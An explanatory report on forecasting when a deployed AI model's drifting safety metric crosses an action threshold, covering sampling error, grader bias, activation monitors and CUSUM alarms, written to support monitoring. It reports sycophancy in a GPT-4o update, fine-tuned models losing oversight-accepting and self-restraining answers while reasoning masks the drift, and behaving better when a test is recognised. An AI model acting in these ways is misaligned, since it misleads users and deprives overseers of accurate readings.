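# Forecasting when a drifting behavioral metric in a deployed AI model will cross its action threshold

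## What is being forecast?

A large language model is the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its behavior can change after release when the developer updates it or alters the instructions and filters around it. For example, it may start to answer some requests of a kind it used to refuse. Developers therefore keep testing models that are already in use. A developer may also commit in advance to a response, such as retraining the model, if the test results get worse than a set threshold. Forecasting a threshold crossing means estimating from the results so far when that will happen. Most of the methods come from engineers, who have long made similar forecasts about worn machine parts, and from medical statisticians, who have made them about the course of a disease. Few studies have applied these methods to AI models.

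### The metric and its true value

A behavioral metric is a repeated measurement of how often a model does something, such as complying with harmful requests, making false statements, or telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Developers publish many such numbers when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied a September release, includes a safe completion rate (the share of responses that OpenAI's policies do not disallow) and a hallucination rate (the share of answers with any factual error). These numbers do not always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models.

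A measured rate is an estimate of the true rate, which can't be observed directly. Suppose a model would comply with exactly 1% of all the requests that a test could draw on. That 1% is the true rate. In a weekly test of 2,000 requests, the model would comply 20 times on average, but a count of 15 or 26 would not be surprising. The measured rate is that week's count divided by 2,000.

A longer test reduces random error but not the difference between the test and ordinary use. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. So "true rate" has to mean the true rate on the kind of request that the test contains, which may be far from the rate among everyday users. OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders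 and datasets change over time. Tracking a metric for months requires keeping all three fixed, because a stricter grader will make the model appear to have gotten worse even if its behavior hasn't changed.

Drift is a change over time in the true value of the metric. It can be gradual or a step change, which typically happens when the developer updates the model or the system around it. A bad week caused by chance is not drift, and neither is a jump caused by a new grader.

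The action threshold is the level of the metric, fixed in advance, at which the developer must respond. The formal trigger occurs when the measured metric reaches that level. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published two thresholds for deploying a model, which have the same form as action thresholds for a model already in service. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under neutral questioning with its answers under pressure to lie. For deployed models, a later version of the framework (xAI, 2026) describes automatic alerts when a metric breaches a threshold, a full risk assessment at least once a year, and possible extra evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident.

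### An invented assistant

In this invented example, a company runs an AI assistant and tests it every week on 2,000 harmful requests. In week 0 the assistant complies with 20 of them, a baseline of 1.0%. In week 10 it complies with 40, or 2.0%. The company has promised to repair the assistant if the rate reaches 3.0%, or 60 requests. Staff look at the result once a week, so the review interval is one week. A repair might mean retraining the model or building a new filter, then checking that the fix works. The lead time, from the decision to repair until the repaired assistant is in service, is four weeks.

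It is now week 10. When will the assistant reach 3.0%?

### The crossing time

The quantity in question is the crossing time:

$$T = \min\{t : D(t) \ge D_0\}$$

Here $D(t)$ is the true metric at time $t$ and $D_0$ is the action threshold, so $T$ is the first time the true metric is at or above the threshold. If the assistant's true rate has risen in a straight line from 1.0% to 2.0%, it gains 0.1 percentage points a week, and $T$ is week 20 if the rise continues at that rate.

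Statisticians call the time when a process first reaches a threshold its first hitting time or first-passage time. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models of it from medicine, engineering and economics, where the event might be a death, a machine failure or the end of a strike. They note that in most applications the underlying process is latent, or not directly observable. In those applications, the crossing can't be observed directly either.

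The company cannot observe the true rate, $D(t)$, directly. The weekly test gives a noisy reading of it, and the formal trigger depends on that reading. When the true rate is exactly 3.0%, a test of 2,000 requests will come out at 3.0% or higher only about half the time. When the true rate is still 2.6%, the test will come out that high about one time in seven. The trigger can therefore fire weeks before the true rate crosses the threshold or some time after, so forecasting the crossing is not quite the same as forecasting the trigger.

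The metric may also never cross the threshold. The assistant's rate, for example, might level off at 2.4% and stay there. A method that always produces a date assumes this can't happen. Lee and Whitmore allow for it by letting the hitting time be infinite with some probability, as when a treatment cures a patient of an otherwise fatal disease.

### Why one date is not enough

In week 10, nobody knows how fast the true rate has been rising, whether it will keep rising, or whether next month's update will shift it. The forecast should therefore be a probability distribution that gives the chance of crossing by each future date and the chance of not crossing at all.

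A forecast should include the uncertainty around the crossing date because it can affect when a repair needs to begin. Suppose two forecasts for the assistant both have week 20 as the middle estimate, but one puts the chance of a crossing by week 14 at 2% and the other at 25%. Reduced to a single date, they are identical. A repair takes four weeks, so one that begins today will not be in service before week 14. Under the second forecast, the company has a one-in-four chance of already being too late.

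With a distribution, the company can also ask how likely a crossing is within a given period, which is often the more useful question. Two studies of AI systems take this approach, although both follow single conversations or tasks rather than a metric that a developer tracks for months. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) computes the chance that a language model will fail within the next few turns of an adversarial conversation, and revises it as the conversation goes on. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts when AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email, will break a safety rule. In its model, every agent eventually breaks one with probability 1, but this has little practical meaning because agents stop when they finish their tasks. The chance of a violation within the expected length of the task matters more. Similarly, the company will replace the assistant one day, so it need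 not worry about a crossing that would have come after that.

### Three questions that look like one

When a line on a chart rises, people tend to ask three questions at once: whether the metric has changed, when it will cross the threshold, and whether anyone should act now.

A test for change can show that the metric has moved, but forecasting when it will cross the threshold also requires an assumption about how the drift will continue. In the invented case, chance alone would rarely turn 20 compliances into 40, so the true rate has probably risen. But the whole rise may have come from an update in week 4 that pushed the rate from 1.0% to 2.0%, where it has stayed ever since. The evidence of change would then be strong, but the company would have no particular reason to expect a crossing.

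Whether to act depends on the forecast and on factors such as what a repair costs, how long it takes, and how much harm a week above the threshold does. If the company plans to retire the assistant in week 15, it can reasonably ignore a crossing expected in week 20. If repairs are cheap, it may want to act on a 10% chance of a crossing. *SafetyDrift* separates the forecast from the decision by design. Its predictive model produces the probability of a violation, and the probability at which to raise an alarm is a policy decision, set lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

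A forecast that is accurate on average can still lead to poor scheduling decisions if its errors occur just before a threshold crossing, when the schedule depends on it. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) makes this argument about measuring instruments, which drift until someone recalibrates them. The study therefore considers scheduling recalibration from either the model's single best estimate or a lower quantile, an early date that the crossing will probably come after.

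### What lead time does

If repairs took effect at once, forecasts would be worth much less. The company could wait for the trigger and fix the assistant the same day. With a lead time $L$, a response that begins at the crossing takes effect at $T + L$, and the assistant spends the whole interval above the threshold. For the response to be in place by the crossing, it has to begin by $T - L$. On the straight-line assumption, the dates for the invented assistant are these:

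| Week | True rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | Latest review; a repair that begins now takes effect in week 14 |
| 16 | 2.6% | Last chance to begin a repair that will be ready by the crossing |
| 20 | 3.0% | The true rate crosses the threshold; the trigger fires if the test reads true |
| 24 | 3.4% | A repair that began at the trigger takes effect |

At week 16, the true rate is 2.6%, no rule yet requires the company to act, and a forecast is the only reason to start work. A repair started then is an early action, meaning a response begun because of a forecast, before the formal trigger. It may turn out to have been unnecessary.

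Lead time also determines how far ahead a forecast has to be accurate. If repairs take four weeks, a method that can predict a crossing only two weeks ahead is of little help. The forecast also has to cover the review interval. If the company decides in week 10 to wait for one more result, the earliest possible repair moves from week 14 to week 15, so the company needs to know the chance of a crossing by week 15 before it decides to wait.

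All this counts from the decision to respond, but in practice some time passes before anyone notices that a decision is needed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a study of machine-learning systems that respond to drift within a limited budget of interventions, measures detection delay and recovery time separately. Detection delay runs from the onset of drift to the first alarm. Recovery time runs from the same onset until the risk is back below the safety threshold, so it normally includes both the detection delay and the repair. A developer who quotes only the repair time leaves out the detection delay, which a noisy metric lengthens.

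### What practitioners have to work with

The invented company has a baseline, a threshold, a fixed test and a weekly review. Many real organizations seem to lack some of these, judging by *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), better known as NIST AI 800-4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), based the report on a literature review, which grew from 23 papers to 87, and three workshops in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into themes.

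Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the known barriers to good monitoring. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when developers respond more quickly to what they see. Repairs make forecasting harder because each one interrupts the trend. A more basic problem, according to the literature, is that correct labels for what a system does in use are often late, expensive or nonexistent. Participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. One called recording uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

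The paper lists how often to monitor among the questions the field has not settled. Participants asked what the right cadence was, whether the calendar or events should set it, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The paper adds two questions from the literature, what should prompt a re-evaluation and when re-evaluation can stop. None of the example questions in its summary table is about when a drifting metric will reach a threshold.

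This evidence is qualitative. The organizers chose whom to invite to the smaller workshops, nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes, so the report cannot show how common any of these problems is. It describes the situation in mid-2025, but later documents suggest that the basics remain unsettled. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about incidents involving very advanced AI, still listed monitoring and evidence collection as future work. *Technical primer* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 2, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

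AI developers already do some forecasting, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a forecasting duty. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on internal coding work to anticipate how often it would misbehave, and counted about 53% fewer serious flags than for the previous model. That forecast covered a new model's behavior at release, whereas a crossing-time forecast estimates how long a deployed model's behavior will stay within bounds.

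## How does a deployed model's behavior change, and how precisely can the change be measured?

However much a language model is used, its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same until someone changes them. Drift in a behavioral metric therefore has only a few possible causes. The developer may have altered the weights, the standing instructions or the software that serves the model. Users may be asking for different things or holding longer conversations. Or the measurement itself may have changed. Engineers can extrapolate the wear on a bearing, but most of the documented changes in AI models look nothing like wear, which limits how well a forecaster can extrapolate them.

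### Sudden changes at updates

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

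The episode lasted about five days. A company that tested every Wednesday would have missed it, because April 23 came before the update and April 30 came after the rollback.

Earlier readings would not have helped either, because the cause was new. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Before launch, some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no measurement showed a problem. The automated evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and none of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy.

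OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, the invented assistant's ten-week record would contain about one such update.

Outsiders often can't tell when a model has been updated. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. They tested ChatGPT-5 through its API (the interface software developers use) in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, that used the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much negative behavior, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed.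 GPT-4o hardly changed between the same two months, so a difference in how the two runs were done is unlikely to explain the shift.

Both runs of ChatGPT-5 used the same model name, but the provider can assign that name to a new version, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two readings also can't show whether the change came in one step or several. A line through them would predict further improvement, but a line fits any two points, so the fit isn't evidence of a trend.

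Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, according to Kaplan, reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Few later studies have published a comparable figure.

### Steps that add up to a slope

Several overlapping faults can produce a change that looks gradual. In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic traced complaints about its Claude models to unrelated bugs. One degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's later postmortem, summarized in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude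 Performance Issues* (2025), described three faults: a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler bug. The routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

When a fault affects only some requests, the average over all requests changes with the share affected. Suppose an assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests normally and 5% when a request goes to the wrong server. If one request in 100 is misrouted, the overall rate is 1.04%. If 16 in 100 are, it is 1.64%. This increase comes entirely from the routing and would end when someone fixed it, but on a chart it would look like a growing trend. Anthropic admitted that the faults went unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

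Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

| Date | Change | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 |
| March 26 | Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | April 10 |
| April 16 | Prompt instruction to keep answers short | April 20 |

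Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, neither the company's own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

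These faults reduced quality rather than safety, but a safety metric could move in the same way. A line fitted at the start of April would have predicted further decline, yet all three faults were gone by April 20. Extrapolating a slope made of steps assumes that more steps of about the same size will follow in the same direction. The chart alone doesn't justify that assumption, though knowledge of the release schedule might.

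### Changes that leave a trend

Repeated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) is the most likely source of real gradual drift. Businesses fine-tune models for specialized work, and some training pipelines train a model on its own filtered outputs. Earlier experiments that Kaplan reviews found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals. If a developer retrains every week on similar data, small changes could accumulate in one direction, and the past slope would then help somewhat in predicting the next month. None of the public incidents above shows this gradual pattern, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

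A changing user population can also produce a trend. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. Suppose the invented assistant complies with 1% of ordinary harmful requests but 4% of those that come up in personal conversations. If the second kind grows from none to a third of harmful requests, the rate among real users doubles from 1.0% to 2.0% without any change to the model. The company's weekly test would miss this because it uses the same requests every week, so only a sample of live traffic would show it. The rate can't pass 4%, however far the mix shifts.

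Behavior can also change within one long session. In the 20-turn conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran in the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly early on, with a peak at turn 4, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly toward the end. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code caused the tool to drop older reasoning at every turn after a session had sat idle for an hour, so the model increasingly worked without a record of why it had chosen its actions. Such trends develop over turns and reset with each new session, so they affect a weekly metric only if sessions or the test conversations get longer.

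The most dramatic figures on drift over long sessions come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) modeled 847 workflows in which teams of AI agents work together, and scored their stability on an index from 0 to 1. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. If real agents behaved this way, extending a straight line through the early readings would predict the threshold crossing too late. But the simulation ran no real agents, so the acceleration reflects its assumptions and isn't evidence that real drift accelerates. The results are also inconsistent, because the index fell by 0.54 over those two stretches alone, yet the paper reports that its fastest-falling part lost only 46% over 500 interactions.

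In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) work with real conversations and propose a measure of how much each message shapes the next. They haven't yet tested whether it detects drift.

### Testing the instrument with known amounts of drift

None of these cases shows how small a change a behavioral test can detect. Kaplan addressed this question in October 2026 by treating the test like a laboratory scale, which users check by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass.

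The experiment used two small models with public weights, Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Both models were given three sets of prompts, called batteries. The self-interest battery checks whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. The oversight battery checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two batteries has 30 questions, each worded six ways, for 180 prompts per battery. The third battery has 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate AI model labeled each answer as aligned or not, and Kaplan measured drift as the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers.

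In the null test, each of 40 model versions and settings answered every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so any difference was noise. Self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points between rounds, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

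Kaplan fine-tuned the models on known amounts of bad training data. Every version was trained on the same 6,000 medical questions for the same amount of training, but the share of answers that were subtly harmful varied from none to all. Kaplan compared the models with the version trained only on correct answers so that the side effects of fine-tuning itself would cancel out.

Kaplan used the noise to calculate the smallest detectable drift, which is the change the test would catch 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers varied more. On the harmful-request battery, it was 11 to 23 points. A battery that small would be no use to the invented company, because one compliance in 35 is already 2.9%.

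The choice of metric mattered as much as the number of questions. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though one of the seven, self-interest, had fallen by about 18 points.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's main result concerns the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The last column shows the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of its full shift.

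| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The test detected no drift with reasoning on until 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights got steadily worse as that share rose. The change at 25% harmful data was within the noise, while the changes at higher shares were far outside it. Llama, which never reasons before answering, also drifted, by 19 points at 75% harmful data and 31 points at 100%.

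Kaplan trained a separate version for each dose rather than following one model over time, so the doses don't correspond to weeks. But suppose a company retrained its model every week and the harmful share of its data grew by five percentage points each time. With reasoning on, the metric would stay flat for about 15 weeks and then fall by seven or eight points in the next three. In week 15, a forecaster using that metric would have no drift to extrapolate, while one using answers without reasoning would have had a clear slope for weeks.

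Changing a setting could also expose the hidden drift all at once. The 75% version loses about 30 points when reasoning is turned off, with no change to the weights. Even a little reasoning hides most of the drift; in a separate run at the same dose, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced it from 21 points to 5. Developers do adjust this setting in live products. Anthropic's March 4 change, for example, lowered reasoning effort but did not turn reasoning off.

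Why reasoning hides the drift isn't settled. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answer again. Part of the effect arises because reasoning brings every version close to 100% aligned, which leaves little room for differences. The model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then gave a good one in under 2% of replies, too few to explain the effect.

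Internal readings are an imperfect early warning because they also respond to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading without making the model's behavior worse, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. A monitor that relied on this reading alone would raise false alarms on harmless updates. On some traits, the readings from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could also differ by about 20% of the full shift. Answers given without reasoning are the more practical signal because anyone who can turn the reasoning off can collect them.

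We don't know how far this carries over to the large models in public use. Kaplan tested small models with deliberately bad data, and the evidence for the sudden drop with reasoning on comes mostly from single training runs at each dose, though the runs at 90%, 95% and 99% agree with each other.

### Sampling error in the invented test

The invented company tests a much lower rate than any of Kaplan's, with many more requests. If each request is an independent random draw, the standard error of the measured rate is

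$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of requests. With 2,000 requests, this comes to 0.22 percentage points at a rate of 1% and 0.31 points at 2%. About 95% of readings fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the week-10 result of 2.0% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.6%. On the straight line from the invented example, those are the rates for week 4 and week 16.

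The error on the difference between the first and last tests is the square root of $0.22^2 + 0.31^2$, or about 0.38 points. The measured rise of 1.0 point is 2.6 times that, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. But by Kaplan's standard, the smallest rise that two such tests would reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.38, or about 1.1 points, so they could have missed a true rise of 1.0 point.

Comparing two neighboring weeks shows almost nothing about the trend. The true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, while the noise in the difference between two weekly results is about 0.44 points when the rate is near 2%. The measured rate would fall in about four weeks out of ten while the true rate kept rising. Statistical alarms therefore pool many weeks of results, and the remaining noise widens the range of any forecast based on the slope.

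Halving the error takes four times as many requests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same calculation, distinguishing 1.0% from 1.5% takes about 7,700 requests per test, nearly four weeks' worth for the company.

Reusing the same requests every week, as the company does, reduces the noise somewhat. Requests that the model always refuses or always answers add no noise, so the weekly variation comes only from borderline requests. The formula therefore overstates the weekly noise for a fixed test, perhaps by a lot if a few requests account for most of the compliance. However, the result describes only those 2,000 requests and may not hold for others like them.

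The assumption that requests are independent is even less likely to hold if many of them are rewordings of each other, because six versions of one question don't provide six independent pieces of evidence. In most of Kaplan's comparisons, this clustering increased the variance, by a factor of up to three where the drift was largest. If it tripled the variance in the invented test, 2,000 requests would be equivalent to about 670 independent ones, and the error at 2% would grow from 0.31 to 0.54 percentage points. The remedy is to treat the question as the unit when computing the interval, and to use the budget for new questions instead of new wordings.

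Some noise comes from outside the test. Readings of Kaplan's unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. Most of the largest gap disappeared after Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position, so that gap may have been partly a scoring problem.

### Errors from the grader

A person or an AI model has to judge whether each answer counts as compliance, and human graders are far from consistent. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants scored every turn for eight behaviors, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.41. Each assistant agreed more with an AI judge than with the other assistant. The study's main conclusions held whichever grader it used.

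AI judges can be very repeatable. When Kaplan's classifier scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge. That seems right for batteries on which a model fails 5% or 40% of the time, but it may not hold at the low rates that safety thresholds often involve. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in 200 as compliance, it adds about ten false cases to the assistant's 20 real ones in week 0.

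A judge can also make the same errors consistently. Kaplan argues that constant blind spots mostly cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. This is a good argument for using a judge to detect drift, but the bias remains when the measured rate is compared with a fixed threshold. Kaplan's own classifier of medical advice caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful. Suppose the company's grader misses compliance at the same rate and never raises a false alarm. A measured 2.0% in week 10 then means a true rate of 2.6%. The true rate will pass 3.0% around week 13, when the measured rate is only 2.3%, but the formal trigger won't fire until about week 20. Since a repair takes four weeks, the company would already be too late in week 10, even though the measured rate would suggest it had about ten weeks left.

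People can find this kind of bias by labeling a sample of answers themselves, including many that the grader passed. Kaplan's reviewers checked 60 replies from across the batteries and another 72 to harmful requests. For a 1% rate, the sample would have to be much larger or weighted toward doubtful cases, because 72 random refusals might well contain no missed compliance.

### Tests that don't match real use

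Even with perfect grading, a test measures only the behavior it elicits. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface that ordinary people use. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving worse in the chat interface. OpenAI presents the API and the chat interface as serving the same models. A company that tests through the API can't apply a fixed correction for the difference, because a correction based on GPT-4o would have had the wrong sign for ChatGPT-5.

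A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. The two AI judges in Kaplan's study rated how much the questions looked like a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. This didn't appear to distort the results, since answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted about as much as answers to the rest. In one condition the model's reasoning mentioned being tested on 75% of questions, and its answers showed no drift. But Kaplan studied drift that nobody was trying to hide, so the result is little evidence about a model that conceals its behavior on purpose.

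A constant effect of test recognition would affect a forecast in the same way as a constant bias in the grader. Growing recognition would be worse, because if each new version is better at spotting tests, the measured rate can fall while the rate among real users stays the same or rises. The predicted crossing will then move later when it should move earlier.

### Instruments that age

Some monitors read a model's internal activity and flag harmful requests or private information as they appear. Developers usually train such a monitor once and leave it unchanged while the model keeps changing. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained simple monitors on two open models, froze the monitors, updated the models in twelve different ways, and then measured the monitors' AUC again. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative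 one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, only about 2% of monitors lost 0.05 or more of AUC. That share was 43% after a common form of lightweight fine-tuning and 54% after fine-tuning on top of a quantized model. Across all these changes, monitors for private information suffered a large loss in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for monitors of refusal and compliance.

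A forecaster can miss drift when the monitor starts detecting a smaller share of cases. If a monitor catches 90% of cases when the true rate is 2.0%, the measured rate is 1.8%. If an update then lowers the share it catches to 80% while the true rate rises to 2.25%, the measured rate is still 1.8%.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, and then altered the embeddings. The classifiers' AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had high confidence, so monitoring confidence alone would probably have missed the failure.

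However, the disturbances were artificial, and some were larger than the paper suggests. The paper equates its critical noise level, 0.02, with a turn of about one degree, which is correct when the whole disturbance points in one direction. For random noise added to each of 896 numbers, the paper's formula implies a turn of about 30 degrees. Duan's results are the better guide to what an ordinary update does because they come from actual fine-tuning, where the typical loss of AUC was around 0.04.

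Duan also found that the information usually survives an update but moves to a slightly different place in the model. Realigning the monitor to the updated model repaired all 111 stale cases in the repair test and required no new labeled examples. For a test based on written answers, the equivalent precaution is simply to keep the replies. Kaplan stored every reply and later rescored many of them with a second judge. A company that keeps its replies can likewise regrade the old weeks when it replaces its grader, so that the same grader scores the whole series.

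## How can a monitor tell that drift has begun?

Results differ from one week to the next mostly by chance, so a useful rule has to add up evidence over many weeks and sound an alarm once chance becomes a poor explanation. Statisticians call this change-point detection. Many of the methods come from factory inspection, and trials on AI systems are recent.

### False alarms and delay

Each rule computes a statistic from the results so far and sounds an alarm when the statistic passes a set level. This alarm level is separate from the action threshold of 3.0%, and the alarm is meant to sound well before the metric reaches that threshold. A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real drift. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this tradeoff as the central problem of the field.

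The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Even with an average run length of 370 weeks, or roughly seven years, about one monitor in eight will sound a false alarm in its first year.

The expected detection delay depends on the size of the change and on the data just before it, since a few low counts can keep the statistic low. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes two conventions for handling this. Lorden's assumes the worst possible run of earlier data, and Pollak's averages over the possible runs.

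### The three-sigma chart

The simplest rule looks only at the latest result. The company expects 20 compliances a week, with a standard deviation (sigma) of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5. It sounds an alarm when

$$x_t > 20 + 3\sqrt{20} = 33.4$$

where $x_t$ is the count in week $t$. Nothing carries over from one week to the next. If the counts followed the expected path of 20, 22, 24 and so on without noise, the chart would sound in week 7, at 34 compliances or 1.7%. If the true rate stayed at 1.0%, a count of 34 or more would turn up about once in 370 weeks.

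The chart catches large jumps quickly but small ones slowly. *Shewhart ARL*, from the software vendor SigmaXL, shows that with normally distributed measurements the chart takes an average of 2 observations to detect a shift of three standard deviations, but 44 to detect a shift of one. In the company's test, a lasting rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would go unnoticed for about 32 weeks on average, because each slightly high count is unremarkable on its own.

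### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the slightly high counts together. For the company, the rule is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 24.7)$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 12. Counts above 24.7 push the statistic up and counts below it pull it down, but never past zero, so a long quiet spell doesn't build up credit that later drift would have to use up.

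| Week | Expected count | Count minus 24.7 | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 28 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 32 | 7.3 | 17.2 |

The alarm sounds in week 6, when the rate is 1.6%. Real counts are noisy, so it could easily come a week or two earlier or later.

The number 24.7 comes from a choice between two hypotheses, that the assistant still complies 20 times a week on average or that it now complies 30 times. Rare events of this kind roughly follow a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities of seeing $x$ compliances is

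$$\log\frac{P(x \mid 30)}{P(x \mid 20)} = x\log\frac{30}{20} - (30-20) \approx 0.405\,(x - 24.7)$$

A count above 24.7 is therefore evidence for a rate of 30 a week, and a count below it is evidence for 20. CUSUM adds up this evidence, leaving out the factor of 0.405. The result equals the largest total over all possible starting weeks. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this equivalence to find shifts in a language model's reasoning. An alarm level of 12 means the counts are about 130 times as probable at 30 a week as at 20.

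The company chooses a reference value of 30 based on the rise it most wants to catch. According to Bourazas's university lectures, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best reference value for normally distributed data is halfway between the old level and the new one. A lower value would make the rule better at catching smaller shifts but slower to catch large ones.

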